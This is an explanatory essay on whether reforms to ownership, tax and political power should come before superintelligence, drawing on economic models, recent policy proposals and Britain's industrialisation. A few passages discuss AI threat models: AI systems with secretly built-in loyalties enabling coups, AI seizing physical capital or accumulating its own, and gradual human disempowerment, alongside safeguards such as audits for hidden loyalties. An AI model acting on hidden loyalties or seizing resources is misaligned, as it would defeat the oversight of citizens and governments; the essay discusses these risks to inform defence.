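# Whether political and economic reforms must come before superintelligence for its benefits to be widely shared

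## The question and the terms it uses

Superintelligence is AI that is far better than the best humans at virtually every intellectual task. If it arrives, and robots improve alongside it, machines could do every economically valuable task more cheaply than people, which is called full automation. Wages would then dwindle, and most income would go to whoever owns the machines, the companies and the land. Economists, philosophers and people in the AI industry disagree about whether governments must change the rules on ownership, tax and political power before that point or can share out the gains afterwards. Many of them think the change would begin with artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do about everything a human mind can do. They also disagree about when AGI and superintelligence will come.

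Suppose two countries, Alder and Birch, are ten years from full automation. Alder's government gives every citizen an equal block of shares in the companies that will own the machines. Birch's government leaves ownership alone and promises that, once the machines do the work, it will tax their owners and pay everyone a yearly sum. Citizens could receive the same income under either plan. In the model in *Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI* (Growiec, Prettner and Szkróbka, 2026), taxing away all income from capital and paying it out equally gives people the same incomes as dividing the capital itself equally. But people in Alder already own their shares, while people in Birch rely on a future parliament to tax the richest people in the country. Growiec and colleagues point out that those owners would have reason to lobby for payments that grow more slowly than profits.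 Alder's plan has a different drawback, because somebody has to give up the shares now, based on a guess about which companies will matter.

Both countries have rough counterparts in American politics. In June 2026, Sen. Bernie Sanders's office described a one-time 50% tax on the stock of the largest AI companies in *Sanders Introduces Legislation to Create $7 Trillion AI Sovereign Wealth Fund*. The stock would go into a public fund, and a 5% yearly dividend would pay everyone in the country a little over $1,000. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, took a position closer to Birch's that month. "Fast economic growth should create the tax base for shared prosperity," he wrote in a post covered by Bloomberg Law in *Anthropic CEO Floats Tax on AI Firms to Fund Universal Income* (2026). Anthropic's own plan, *Policy on the AI Exponential*, falls somewhere between the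 two. The government would widen existing capital accounts at around 5% unemployment, and would turn to new taxes, basic income and wealth funds only if unemployment reached unprecedented levels.

### Where income comes from

National income divides into a labour share, paid for work, and a capital share, paid to the owners of assets. In developed countries the capital share has historically moved between 20 and 40 percent, according to Trammell and Patel in *Capital in the 22nd Century* (2025), so most income has gone to workers. Machines can push the capital share far higher only if capital and labour are gross substitutes, which means that having more of one raises its share of income. They would be under full automation, and in the model of Growiec and colleagues the capital share then approaches 100 percent.

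This matters more because people own assets less equally than they earn wages. The usual measure of inequality is the Gini coefficient, which is 0 when everyone has the same amount and 1 when one person has everything. For the United States, Trammell and Patel put it at 0.42 for income before redistribution, 0.75 for wealth and well over 0.9 for publicly traded shares. The highest income Gini on record for any country is 0.63, for South Africa in 2014.

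Part of what owners receive is economic rent, which Korinek and Lockwood (2026) define in *Public finance in the age of AI* as returns above what it takes to induce an activity. Suppose a firm would build a warehouse for as little as $50,000 a year in profit, but makes $80,000 because it has the only site beside the port. The extra $30,000 is rent. A government can tax away that $30,000 and the firm will still build, but a tax that cuts into the $50,000 may stop it. Nobody made bare land, so all the income from it is rent. This is the usual argument for a land value tax, a yearly tax on the value of land without its buildings.

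### What "widely shared" could mean

A promise to share the gains widely could mean that everyone will have enough to live well, that everyone will get a fair share of the total, or that everyone will keep a lasting say in how things are run. Any one of these could easily happen without the others.

A hypothetical country has 1,000 people who each earn $50,000 a year. Full automation then multiplies the country's income a hundredfold, from $50 million to $5 billion, and ten people own all the machines. They pay each of the other 990 people $200,000 a year. Nobody is poor, and most people have four times their old income. But 99 percent of the population receives only about 4 percent of the total, or $198 million. Each owner keeps roughly $480 million, and the Gini coefficient is 0.95. The owners can also cut the payments whenever they like, because the other 990 own no shares, do no work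 that anyone needs and have no vote that binds the owners. Someone who cares only about living standards could reasonably call this a success. Dividing the income fairly wouldn't guarantee everyone a say either, since a dictator could split the $5 billion evenly and still decide alone what happens next year.

Trammell and Ho (2026), in *Controlling the capital after AGI*, rank the main proposals by how much control they give citizens over the capital:

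- Universal basic income, a regular cash payment from the state to everyone without conditions, gives the least. Citizens can only vote for politicians, who can tax and regulate the firms.
- A sovereign wealth fund, a fund of investments that the state owns, gives somewhat more. The state votes as a shareholder and collects its dividends wherever a company moves.
- Universal basic capital, a grant of income-producing assets to every citizen, gives more again, since people can vote their own shares.
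- At the far end they imagine giving each citizen a switch that shuts down some actual machinery, much as a striking worker withdraws labour.

They admit the ranking is rough. A democratic fund that used its votes aggressively might give people more control than millions of scattered holdings would. Much then depends on who runs the fund. Under the Sanders bill, it would be run by seven commissioners nominated by the President and confirmed by the Senate, so citizens would influence it through the same politicians who would otherwise set the tax.

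### Promises and timing

Birch uses redistribution, which means sharing income through taxes and transfers after people have earned it. Alder uses predistribution, which means sharing ownership and opportunity before the income arrives. Korinek and Lockwood note that a government can predistribute by changing who owns the assets, as Alder does, or by changing what they earn, for instance by steering research towards tools that make workers more productive. Huang and Manning, in *Here's How To Share AI's Future Wealth*, say that redistribution alone would leave people dependent on a basic income that others could reduce, whereas predistribution would make them participants.

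Predistribution and early reform are different things, since a government could hand out shares after full automation or pass a tax on capital long before it. But Huang and Manning allow that a basic income could count as predistribution if it came early enough for people to spend it on skills and equipment.

The main reason to think the date matters is the commitment problem, in which a promise fails because the party that made it will later have the power and the motive to break it. The Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences (2024) used this idea in its background paper for that year's economics prize to explain why harmful institutions last. People have little reason to believe a ruler's promise of reform when the ruler would gain by breaking it later. Daron Acemoglu, one of the laureates, traces the problem to the lack of any outside agency that could force the holders of political power to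 keep their word. Acemoglu and Robinson (2000) argue that elites who faced the threat of revolution had to give up power by extending the vote, because a mere promise to redistribute later would not have been credible.

If that is right, Birch's promise is only as reliable as its citizens' power to enforce it when it comes due. Alder still faces some of this problem, because a later government could dilute the shares or take them back. Investors may also fear that a government which has taken part of their companies once will do it again, which is partly why Korinek and Lockwood consider one-off levies on existing capital impractical.

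Lock-in means that a state of affairs has become very hard to change. A broken promise isn't locked in as long as elections still matter, because voters can punish it at the next one. Trammell and Patel give the example of an elite with a robotic army, which could put down a revolution without needing anyone's support. Forethought's *How to Make the Future Better* raises the possibility that the first division of resources beyond the solar system could shape the future for a very long time, and suggests delaying it. Early reformers can also lock in their own mistakes, so *What projects today could most improve a post-AGI world?* recommends that major new institutions lapse unless lawmakers renew them.

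### Three claims about timing

People who want reform before superintelligence may be claiming either of two things, and critics often answer the wrong one.

*Necessity* is the claim that without prior reform the gains will not be widely shared. Huang and Manning come close to it when they write that by the time the need for redistribution is obvious, those who control the AI economy "may be powerful enough to evade meaningful taxation". To support necessity, one would need many cases in which people without leverage lost out however rich their country became, plus some reason to expect no exception for AI. A few clear counterexamples would weaken it considerably. Trammell and Ho offer a candidate when they note that nearly every developed country makes large and lasting transfers to the elderly, the disabled and the destitute, whose labour the market values little. This counterexample is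 weaker than it looks, because pensioners vote and live among a working majority that pays the taxes and mostly expects to grow old, and full automation would remove that majority.

*Advantage* is the claim that prior reform makes sharing more likely or cheaper. It can be true even if reform after superintelligence remains possible. Korinek and Lockwood make the claim about public finance. They want governments and companies to prepare measures before labour's share of income falls, including public funds that invest in AI, broad ownership of AI companies, and windfall clauses, in which companies pledge to share exceptional profits. Part of their argument is that shares acquired early work as insurance, because they return little if AI stalls and a great deal if it transforms the economy, which is also when revenue from taxes on wages would dry up. Forethought's *Preparing for the Intelligence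 Explosion* adds a political version, in which agreements to share power after AGI are among the things that people cannot simply leave to superintelligence. The relevant evidence compares how places that set their rules before a windfall fared with how places that set them afterwards did, counting the costs of the early schemes. Funds that politicians raided, or that bought the wrong companies, would count against the claim.

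*Postponement* is the claim that delaying reform is as good as reforming first, or better. Ryan Bourne of the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, made a cautious case for it to Semafor in April 2026. By his figures, giving every American $1,000 a month to deal with "a labor-market apocalypse we haven't yet seen" would cost $3.7 trillion a year, half the federal budget. Trammell and Patel make a more hopeful argument that redistribution should get easier as long as democracy lasts, because governments will no longer need to let people keep much of their earnings to encourage them to work hard. Evidence that richer states tax and share more readily would support postponement, and so would evidence that early rules tend to rest on wrong predictions. Signs that people lose political power as their wages fall would count heavily against it, because Trammell and Patel's argument depends on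 the disputed assumption that democracy will last.

The reform-first case consists of necessity and advantage, and the reform-later case is postponement. Refuting necessity doesn't establish postponement. If late reform had a 40 percent chance of success and early reform 70 percent, early reform wouldn't be necessary, but waiting would still be a mistake unless early reform had large drawbacks. Some proposals combine the two by passing a law now that takes effect later. Alex Bores, a New York legislator whom Semafor contrasted with Bourne, wants a law now that would start payments only when economic indicators cross a set threshold. This would address much of Bourne's objection about cost, but the payments would still depend on whoever holds power when the threshold is crossed.

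Whether reform can plausibly be postponed also depends on what "widely shared" means. In the country of 1,000 people, 4 percent of income was enough to make everyone comfortable, and owners might give up that much out of kindness or to avoid unrest, but it is harder to see why they would later hand over control.

### What there is to reform, and who the AI obeys

The reforms in dispute concern land, tax and welfare, and governance. Land reforms change who owns land or who collects its rent. Tax and welfare reforms cover what the state collects when wages shrink and what it pays out. Governance reforms change how governments, companies and AI projects are controlled. For example, a national project to build superintelligence would hold enormous power, and *What projects today could most improve a post-AGI world?* calls for checks and balances inside it. Many proposals fall into more than one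 group. The Sanders bill is a tax, but it also concerns governance because it collects voting shares.

Both sides usually assume that AI will obey someone. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Dos Capital*, lists premises that Trammell and Patel leave implicit, including that humans remain the main holders of capital and that everyone keeps respecting property claims of any size. Growiec and colleagues explicitly assume, in their policy analysis, that AI will not seize the world's physical capital. If it did, they write, "our own humble redistribution policies will become irrelevant". Alder's shares and Birch's tax would then be equally worthless, and the order of reform would make no difference. Growiec and colleagues also describe a milder case, in which AI respects human property but accumulates capital of its own. Inequality among humans might even decline in that case, while the human share of the economy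 shrank towards zero.

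## Bargaining power when work is no longer needed

Suppose AI does obey people and leaves their property alone. Most of them could still lose out, because they might have nothing left to bargain with. This worry is the core of the reform-first case, which runs roughly as follows:

1. Governments and employers treat ordinary people well partly because they need them to work, pay taxes and fight.
2. Full automation ends that need.
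3. Governments and owners then have little reason to keep old concessions or make new ones.
4. So people should win the reforms they want while they can still withhold something.

Few people deny that full automation would end the need for workers, but people disagree about how much their present treatment depends on that need, and about whether reforms won while workers are still needed would last afterward.

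### Why the powerful look after people

Drago and Laine (2025), in *The Intelligence Curse*, argue that states and companies care about ordinary people because people bring in money and can threaten their hold on power. A state that taxes its citizens gets richer when they do, so it builds schools, roads and reliable courts. A software company that is short of engineers gives them free meals and does their laundry. Self-interest is enough to motivate both. The title alludes to the "resource curse", the tendency of countries that live off oil or minerals to neglect their people.

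*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) stresses that governments also need people to carry out orders. Even a totalitarian state has to staff its police. It can't treat its soldiers' families too badly, and soldiers can refuse to shoot. Following the sociologist Charles Tilly, the paper traces mass schooling and wider political rights partly to the state's need for skilled workers and motivated armies. People also steer society deliberately, by voting and by choosing what to buy. But Kulveit and colleagues suspect that being needed matters more, and that this is easy to miss because nobody has ever seen a society that didn't need its people.

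Drago and Laine's book gives an ancient example of how military technology might shift power. Bronze was so scarce that only a small elite of charioteers could carry bronze weapons, and they dominated. Iron was plentiful enough to arm whole armies of foot soldiers, and as it spread, power became less concentrated and economic inequality fell. One episode can't prove much, since a lot else changed over the same centuries.

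One chapter of the book, a revised version of Rudolf Laine's essay on capital after AGI, argues that individuals would also lose their chance to rise. Talent is surprisingly hard to buy today because it is scarce, investors struggle to recognise it, and gifted people often care about something other than pay. AI would remove all three obstacles, because anyone with enough computing power could run as many copies of a brilliant AI researcher as they liked. An investment fund could launch hundreds of companies run by AI instead of looking for a human founder. People who started without capital would then find it very hard to gain power. In the best case Laine describes, the world resembles a richer, more unequal and more static Norway, where everybody lives well but only owners of capital can change anything important. That would meet the standard of enough for everyone but not the standard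 of a lasting say.

Carvalho (2025) argues in *The Political-Economic Risks of AI* that the result could be worse than feudalism. A feudal lord couldn't grow his own food or run his own estate, so he needed peasants, a steward and a blacksmith, and custom bound him to them. Carvalho imagines a family that owns a car factory and converts it to make robots, which farm the family's land, cook its meals and clean its house. The family no longer needs workers or customers. It also stops paying most of its taxes, because it no longer sells cars, pays wages or buys food. Carvalho presents this as a tail risk, an unlikely outcome bad enough to prepare for.

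People could lose their bargaining power without a coup. Kulveit and colleagues describe a gradual process in which companies and officials hand work to AI because it does the work better, and those who refuse fall behind their competitors. People could also lose leverage sooner than the technology alone would suggest. Carvalho gives the example of a student who reads that an AI program has gone from beating 50 percent of human programmers to beating 85 percent, and decides not to learn to code. If enough students do the same, the program might beat 95 percent of the next cohort of programmers without getting any better.

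*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) criticises such gradual scenarios for assuming that AI progress continues uninterrupted while people lose their power. People who have lost half their leverage can still use the other half, and mass layoffs would give them a strong reason to do so. A long period of partial automation might therefore be a good time to bargain for reform, but a short one would be much more dangerous. Drago and Laine worry that a society could realise full automation is coming and then undergo it within a single election cycle.

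### Why elites gave people the vote

The best-known model of this kind of bargaining is in Acemoglu and Robinson's *Why Did the West Extend the Franchise?* (2000). The model describes a country with a rich elite, which holds all the political power, and a poor majority. In most years the poor can't organise a revolt, but each year there is some probability, *q*, that they can. A revolt would destroy part of the country's capital and let the poor seize the rest. When the poor can revolt, the elite moves first. It can hand over some income and keep power, or give everyone the vote, after which the poor majority sets taxes for good. The poor then decide whether to revolt.

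In an illustration with invented numbers, each poor person earns 10 a year. The highest workable tax on everyone's income would leave each of them with 15 a year, and a revolution would leave each with 12 a year forever. People value a payment next year at 90 percent of the same payment today, so a permanent income of 10 a year is worth 100 now. A revolution is then worth 120 to a poor person, and democracy, at 15 a year, is worth 150.

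If the elite stays in power and promises the poor 5 a year, the poor know it will pay this year and in any later year when they could revolt, but not in other years. The promise is therefore worth 5 now plus 45 × *q* in later years, where *q* is the chance that they can revolt in a given year. This comes on top of the 100 they have anyway. If they can revolt one year in ten, the total is 109.5, which is less than the 120 they would get from a revolution, so they reject the promise and the elite has to give them the vote. If they can revolt every other year, the total is 127.5 and they accept. The promise and a revolution are worth the same to them when *q* is one in three.

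A well-organised working class may end up with transfers instead of the vote, because it can always threaten revolt, which makes the elite's promises believable. Acemoglu and Robinson suggest this might explain why Germany, which had the most developed socialist party of the nineteenth century, created a welfare state.

Lecture slides by Acemoglu (2026), *Institutional Change, Democratization and Persistence*, describe the vote as a way of turning *de facto* power into *de jure* power. People have *de facto* power when they can riot or revolt, but this power comes and goes. *De jure* power, which formal institutions grant, tends to last longer. So people who are strong now but expect to be weak later should ask for rights instead of money.

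Full automation would push *q* towards zero. While *q* is low but above zero, the elite has to offer the vote whenever a revolt threatens, because nobody would believe a lesser promise. Once *q* reaches zero, no revolt ever threatens and the elite offers nothing. The poor would still have reason to revolt, but they would no longer be able to. In Acemoglu's version, revolution is tempting whenever the rich receive a larger share of income than the share of the economy a revolution would destroy, and that would nearly always be true if almost all income went to capital. If the model is right, people should press hardest for lasting rights just before they lose their leverage.

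But the model assumes that nobody can take the vote away. Acemoglu and Robinson defend this in a footnote, admitting that coups happen but saying that it is difficult to exclude people once they have the vote and political parties exist. Part of that difficulty surely comes from people's ability to resist, which automation would reduce. The model therefore gives people a much better reason to want the vote before automation than to expect to keep it afterwards.

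There is also a limit on how much voters can tax the rich. In the model, the rich can move their capital out of the market and into production at home, which the state can't tax. The owner of capital that earns 10 in the market and would earn 6 at home will move it if the tax exceeds 40 percent. Carvalho's self-sufficient family is an extreme case of this. If robots raised the return at home to 9, the highest workable tax would fall to 10 percent, even in a perfect democracy. A government that could tax the robots or the land directly would not face this limit.

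The historical support is mixed as well. Acemoglu and Robinson conclude that fear of revolution mattered most in extending the vote to the poor in Britain, France, Germany and Sweden. They also discuss three rival explanations: elites came to hold more enlightened values, elite factions competed for new supporters, or the middle class drove the change. They accept that these probably contributed, especially to votes for women. So a large part of today's electorate may owe its vote to something other than fear, which gives some reason to hope that values or rivalry among elites will protect people later. Acemoglu doubts the explanation based on values, because democracy has generally arisen during intense conflict.

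The vote also doesn't guarantee a more equal society. Acemoglu, Robinson and two co-authors concluded that democracy has ambiguous effects on inequality, because it changes the structure of the economy as well as taxes. Acemoglu and Robinson also amended their original paper in *Why did the West Extend the Franchise? A Correction* (2018), though Acemoglu was still teaching its central argument in 2026.

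### What happens to a promised payment

A simpler example, again with invented numbers, shows how losing leverage can undermine a promise like Birch's. If the elite refuses people's demand for a transfer, it must either put up with strikes and unrest or pay for repression, so it will concede no more than the cheaper of the two would cost. Before automation, unrest would cost the elite 40 and repression 25, so it promises people a transfer of 25 a year. After automation, strikes no longer disrupt anything and unrest costs only 2, while robot police cut the cost of repression to 1. The elite now has a reason to reduce the transfer from 25 to 1.

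The country's wealth doesn't affect this calculation. If the elite's income rose from 100 to 10,000, the promised 25 would fall from a quarter of its income to a quarter of one percent. The elite might well keep paying out of decency, and people who favour later reform can reasonably point out how little of its income that would take, but everyone receiving the money would then depend on the elite's goodwill.

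Judging by the same numbers, an early reform would protect the whole transfer if it made both repression and refusal expensive for the elite, but not if it did only one. If strict limits on robot police raised the cost of repression to 40, the elite could still ignore the protesters, who can't do it any harm. If instead every citizen received one of Trammell and Ho's shutdown switches, refusing would cost the elite 40, but it could still cheaply arrest anyone who reached for a switch.

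| Situation | Loss from refusing | Cost of repression | Amount paid out of the promised 25 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before automation | 40 | 25 | 25 |
| After automation | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| After automation, with limits on robot police | 2 | 40 | 2 |
| After automation, with switches for citizens | 40 | 1 | 1 |
| After automation, with both | 40 | 40 | 25 |

The example leaves out kindness, habit, law and quarrels within the elite. Most replies to the leverage argument rely on at least one of these.

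### Who protects pensioners?

Trammell and Ho suspect that the leverage argument is too fatalistic. In their account, rich countries already support the old and the disabled because taxpayers police one another. If one rich person cheats on his taxes, everyone else's taxes fund the legal system that makes him pay, and the others keep contributing because it would catch them too. This could in principle continue after work loses its value. But they admit that a similar logic could sustain charity forever without any law, if owners cooperated only with other owners who gave. A shock or a new deal among the wealthy could end that arrangement, and Trammell and Ho know of nobody who proposes relying on it.

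Whether pensioners are a good precedent depends on what protects them now. Votes can't be the whole explanation, because governments also support people with severe disabilities, who are far too few to decide elections. But disabled people have relatives who work and vote. After full automation, everybody might still be able to vote, at least initially, but nobody would have working relatives.

Norms might be enough on their own, since many people think it is wrong to let the old go hungry, but they apparently count for much less without votes and family ties behind them. The poor of other countries are the largest group with no vote in a rich country and few relatives working there. Rich countries give them some aid, but spend far less on them than on their own pensioners. This comparison may be too pessimistic, because norms toward fellow citizens are stronger than norms toward foreigners.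 Carvalho would say it isn't, because he expects owners who live among robots to stop identifying with the rest of their country.

The pensioner example shows that useful people aren't the only ones who get looked after, but we can't infer from it what happens when almost nobody is useful.

Trammell and Patel, in *Capital in the 22nd Century*, suggest that people may also have power because they can cause disruption. People without jobs can't strike, but they can block roads and cut power lines. Whether that would still work depends on surveillance and weapons. Carvalho cites research finding that local governments in China respond to unrest by buying facial-recognition systems, and that these purchases quell it. Kulveit and colleagues expect a state with advanced AI to spot protests before they become a problem. Drago and Laine mostly agree, though they say cheap drones could conceivably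 help rebels defeat an established army. On balance, the ability to disrupt looks like weak protection, and perhaps undesirable, since a society that depended on sabotage to keep its government accountable would be unpleasant to live in.

Trammell and Patel's other suggestion is that people could keep democracy on purpose. Most of the disagreement about timing seems to turn on this. 

If voters keep control of the state, they can put off decisions about taxes and basic incomes until they know what the new economy looks like. But waiting seems to require that they secure that control before anyone who wants to end elections has the machines to do it.

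### Would an early law hold?

If promises fail once people lose their leverage, the laws reformers want might fail too, since a parliament can repeal them and a government with a robot army can ignore them. Drago and Laine similarly argue that autocrats who buy off a revolt with welfare can always return to repression. Yet they also propose that constitutions should require governments to meet basic needs, and a ruler who could abandon a welfare state could also abandon that requirement.

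If a constitution can't sufficiently protect generals who hand over power, it probably can't protect unemployed citizens either. Fearon and Francois (2026) argue in *A Theory of Elite-Initiated Democratization, Illustrated With the Case of Myanmar* that giving the old elite a constitutional veto doesn't protect it sufficiently. In their account, what looks like a transition to democracy is a deal to share power in which the old elite keeps real control.

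A law still has some advantages over a promise. Repealing it is public, which gives opponents a clear moment to object. Owners may also want working courts to protect them from each other, and those courts could protect everyone else too. Carvalho thinks citizens may end up relying on rivalry between elite factions, or on one sympathetic faction. These protections all weaken as fewer people control more of the machines.

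Early laws would probably last longer if they changed what a future government was able to do. A basic income law only requires that government to pay. If police robots could not use force without a judge's approval, a president who wanted to break the law would have to win over the judge or rebuild the robots.

Kulveit and colleagues give another reason not to start with payments alone. A government that taxes AI profits and distributes the revenue no longer depends on its citizens for income, while they depend on it for food and rent. Redistribution would relieve poverty but also give the state new leverage over the people it supports.

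Laine's chapter argues that radical redistribution after AGI is unlikely. It cites *The Great Leveler*, a history which concludes that large reductions in inequality have come from total war, violent revolution, state collapse and pandemics. This evidence counts just as much against radical redistribution before AGI, so it can't show which order is better.

### Reforms to political power

Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar describe AI-enabled coups, in which a small group uses AI to seize power without many supporters. Past plotters needed soldiers and officials to cooperate. AI systems could replace those people, and might obey one leader or have a loyalty that someone secretly built in. The remedies proposed by the three writers and others mostly aim to stop any one person from commanding such systems alone.

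Governments could require that military and police AI follow the law, refuse to help with a coup, and answer to more than one person. Drago and Laine note that software could enforce permissions that armies now enforce through custom. That is frightening if one person sets the permissions, but a legislature could also require several independent approvals before machines used force against citizens. Such rules could slow an army in an emergency. They would also give a lot of power to whoever wrote and updated the software, so outsiders would have to inspect it.

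**Legislatures and courts.** Drago and Laine worry that a president with fast AI advisers could act long before a court or parliament could respond, so they want governments to speed up both. Legislators would also need capable AI of their own, because if they used the president's system, they would be relying on the office they are supposed to check. Kulveit and colleagues suggest AI delegates that argue for individual citizens' interests, along with faster and more representative democratic procedures. Carvalho would choose some legislators by lot, as ancient Athens chose its council members, so that people with no ties to the AI industry held some of the seats. He accepts that this could reduce expertise and accountability, but expects human expertise to matter less once AI can supply it.

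**AI companies.** Outside inspectors could test models for hidden loyalties and check who inside a company can use its strongest systems. Drago and Laine suggest that AI auditors could do some of this without leaking trade secrets. They would also bar AI systems from owning assets or sitting on company boards. Carvalho wants competition regulators to look at how much of the whole economy one person controls, as well as market shares. In his example, someone buys 51 percent of a company, which buys 51 percent of ten others, each of which buys 51 percent of ten more. That person then controls $300 billion worth of companies with a claim on only 30 percent of their profits.

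Most of these reforms would cost far less than a basic income, so Bourne's objection to spending trillions on a crisis that hasn't arrived hardly applies to them. Competition between countries is a bigger obstacle. Kulveit and colleagues warn that a country which limits its use of AI may fall behind one that doesn't, and that companies will work harder to get around a rule the more it costs them. They therefore expect limits on AI's influence to be mostly stopgaps, and say nobody yet has a concrete, plausible plan for preventing the gradual loss of human power.

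## Britain's industrialisation: wages, poor relief and the vote

Britain was the first country to industrialise, and nearly nine in ten of its men could not vote at the time. Ordinary people got most of their share of the gains well after the new machines arrived. Wages began to keep up with output around 1840, just over half of men could vote after 1884, and Parliament passed a law for old-age pensions in 1908. This history gives some support to the view that distribution can wait. But the first of these gains took about sixty years to arrive, and employers needed workers throughout.

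### Did wages really stand still?

Allen (2009), in *Engels' pause*, named the period from 1780 to 1840 after Friedrich Engels, who wrote in 1845 that English factory owners were growing rich on their workers' misery. By Allen's figures, output per worker rose by 46 percent in that period, while real wages (wages adjusted for the cost of living) rose by only 12 percent. Someone who started work at twenty in 1780 would have been eighty when wages began to catch up. Between 1840 and 1900, real wages rose by 123 percent and output per worker by 90 percent.

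Allen took his output figures from the economic historians Nicholas Crafts and Knick Harley. For wages he adapted a series by Charles Feinstein, who had divided the average earnings of manual workers by a cost-of-living index. Allen added 14 percent to cover better-paid people, such as clerks and shopkeepers, and multiplied the result by the number of workers to get total wages. He estimated total land rents in a similar way and counted the rest of national income as profit. By these estimates, labour's share fell from about 60 percent in the late eighteenth century to about half in the mid-nineteenth, while capital's share rose from 20 percent to over 40 percent. Because profit is what remains, any error in the wage or output figures also affects the profit estimate.

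Other historians have disputed the wage figures. Many earlier researchers turned daily wages into yearly incomes by assuming that everyone worked 250 days a year. In *Unreal wages?*, Humphries and Weisdorf (2018) instead used 6,800 payments to men hired by the year, adding the value of their board and lodging. By comparing yearly with daily pay, they infer that the working year grew from under 150 days in the Middle Ages to well over 300 during the Industrial Revolution. Their income estimates grow faster than Feinstein's, but if they are right, workers earned part of the increase by working more days.

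Crafts (2020), in *Slow Real Wage Growth During the Industrial Revolution*, corrected Allen's 46 percent to 39 and set out how far the wage estimates differ:

| Measure | Growth, 1780–1840 |
|---|---|
| Output per worker, as Crafts corrected it | 39% |
| Real wages, Feinstein | 12% |
| Real wages, Feinstein's earnings with Allen's price index | 18% |
| Real wages, Humphries and Weisdorf | 35% |
| Real wages, Gregory Clark | 46.5% |

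If Clark is right, wages did not lag behind output over these sixty years. Allen replies that Clark's price index is better than Feinstein's in some respects and worse in others, and that an index combining the best of both is much closer to Feinstein's. He adds that even in Clark's data, wages stop rising for a while. Crafts also sees no good reason to prefer Clark's wage data or those of Humphries and Weisdorf. So wages probably did lag behind output, but by less than Allen's headline figures suggest.

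Even if wages lagged, workers' share of income may not have fallen. Suppose a mill pays half its revenue to its weavers. New machines let each weaver make twice as much cloth, but the price of cloth halves and the price of bread stays the same. The mill's revenue is unchanged, and the weavers still get half of it. They can't buy any more bread than before, and most of the gain has gone to people who buy cloth, many of them abroad.

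Crafts estimates that pay, measured against the prices of what Britain produced, rose by 39.8 percent between 1770 and 1840, almost as much as output per worker, which rose by 43.9 percent. Measured against the cost of living, pay rose by only 27.1 percent. In his figures, labour's share of income rose from 55.8 percent in 1800 to 60.2 percent in 1860, whereas in Allen's data it fell to 44.4 percent. Capital's share grew a lot, but in Crafts's figures it grew at the expense of landowners. He concludes that Britain's industrialisation is not a precedent for technology sharply reducing labour's share.

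That seems right about the national average, but some workers did much worse. Handloom weavers' wages rose from 75 pence a week in 1770 to a peak of 276 pence in 1805, then fell back to 75 pence by 1830 as the power loom took over their work. Their numbers fell from 240,000 in 1820 to 43,000 in 1850. They are this history's closest parallel to workers under full automation, because a machine could do their whole job, but their children could still go into other trades.

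### Why wages caught up

In Allen's explanation, the pause ended once capitalists had saved enough to equip the workforce properly. Britain's new techniques needed a great deal of capital, including housing for growing cities, and capital was scarce. The profit rate therefore rose from around 10 percent to over 20 percent. Workers on average saved nothing, so the investment had to come out of profits and rents. By the middle of the century there was enough capital for better techniques to raise wages as well as output. When Allen reruns his model without Britain's rapid population growth, the pause disappears, because there are fewer new workers to equip.

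This recovery depended on workers being hard to replace. Economists measure how easily one input can replace another by the elasticity of substitution, which must be above 1 for capital and labour to be gross substitutes. Allen estimates that it was about 0.2 in 1810. At that level, adding capital makes workers scarce relative to capital and raises their pay. Under full automation, adding machines would instead raise the share of income going to their owners. The British recovery might be a good guide to a long period of partial automation, but it gives no reason to expect wages to recover once machines can do everything.

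The British case is also weak evidence about redistributing gains after they have been made, because there was hardly any redistribution. Wages had been rising for a quarter of a century before many urban working men got the vote.

### A welfare system older than the factories

England had a national system of poor relief long before it had factories. Under the Poor Law of 1601, each parish, the basic unit of local government, had to tax property to support its poor. Officials called overseers put the able-bodied to work, found apprenticeships for poor children and gave money to people too old or ill to work, according to the economic historian George Boyer. In 1795, when bread was expensive, magistrates at Speenhamland in Berkshire guaranteed each household a minimum income based on the price of bread and family size. Other parts of southern England used similar scales in bad years. About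 one person in nine received relief in 1802–03, and spending peaked at 2.7 percent of national income in 1818–20.

The poor relief system had a serious flaw. In rural parishes, people with more property had more votes, so large farmers were usually in control. In grain-growing areas, they laid off labourers in the winter, left the parish to support them and hired them again for the harvest. Shopkeepers and family farmers, who hired no labourers, therefore paid part of the large farmers' wage bill.

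Still, relief seems to have helped keep the peace. Sir Matthew Hale, a senior judge, warned in 1683 that where many people are very poor, "the Rich cannot long or safely continue to be wealthy". *What Did the Old Poor Law Really Accomplish?* (Greif and Iyigun, 2013) compares the money available for relief in 39 English counties at six dates between 1685 and 1815 with the number of food riots in the years after each date. Counties with substantially more relief per head (one standard deviation more) had roughly half as many riots.

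The result is weaker than it sounds. For most dates, Greif and Iyigun had to measure relief by the total each county raised in local taxes, only part of which went to the poor. The effect is also no longer statistically significant once they account for periods when riots were more common everywhere. It becomes significant again when they exclude the years after 1815, when counties with more relief had more riots. So relief probably reduced unrest in the eighteenth century but stopped doing so in the early nineteenth.

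If the eighteenth-century effect is real, relief helped the rich as well. Textile workers often rioted against new machines, and Greif and Iyigun (2013), in *Social Organizations, Violence, and Modern Growth*, argue that such disorder held back innovation. This is good evidence that early reform is an advantage, since England already had a welfare system when the upheaval began.

But Parliament cut poor relief back halfway through this period. *Welfare reform, 1834* recounts that Smith, Bentham, Malthus and Ricardo had all claimed that relief increased poverty. Political economists drafted the new law, the Poor Law Amendment Act of 1834. It grouped parishes into larger unions, most of which built workhouses, and a central commission tried to stop the unions from giving able-bodied people relief in their own homes. Historians disagree about how far local officials obeyed, but Boyer has no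 doubt that spending fell. He estimates that real relief per head fell by 43 percent between 1831 and 1841. By Allen's figures, wages were only just starting to catch up at that time.

The timing does not fit well with a simple version of the leverage argument. In 1830 and 1831, farm labourers across southern England burned haystacks and smashed threshing machines in the Swing riots, so they could evidently still cause trouble. Yet Boyer lists the riots among the reasons the government set up the commission that recommended cutting relief. Labourers gained little from being able to threaten the rich when the rich had decided that relief was part of the problem.

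The people who lost most in 1834 had no say in the decision. The Poor Law gave them a legal right to support but no power to defend it. The law lasted as long as it did because taxpayers and employers found it useful. A basic income introduced before superintelligence could end the same way if its recipients had lost their political power.

### Who got the vote, and why

Britain extended the vote in stages. *Democratizing from Within* (Basu, Boix and colleagues, 2022) estimates that 11.8 percent of men could vote before the Reform Act of 1832 and 17.4 percent after it. The 1867 Act raised the figure to 33 percent, and the 1884 Act raised it to about 55 percent. All men and most women got the vote in 1918, and women under 30 got it in 1928.

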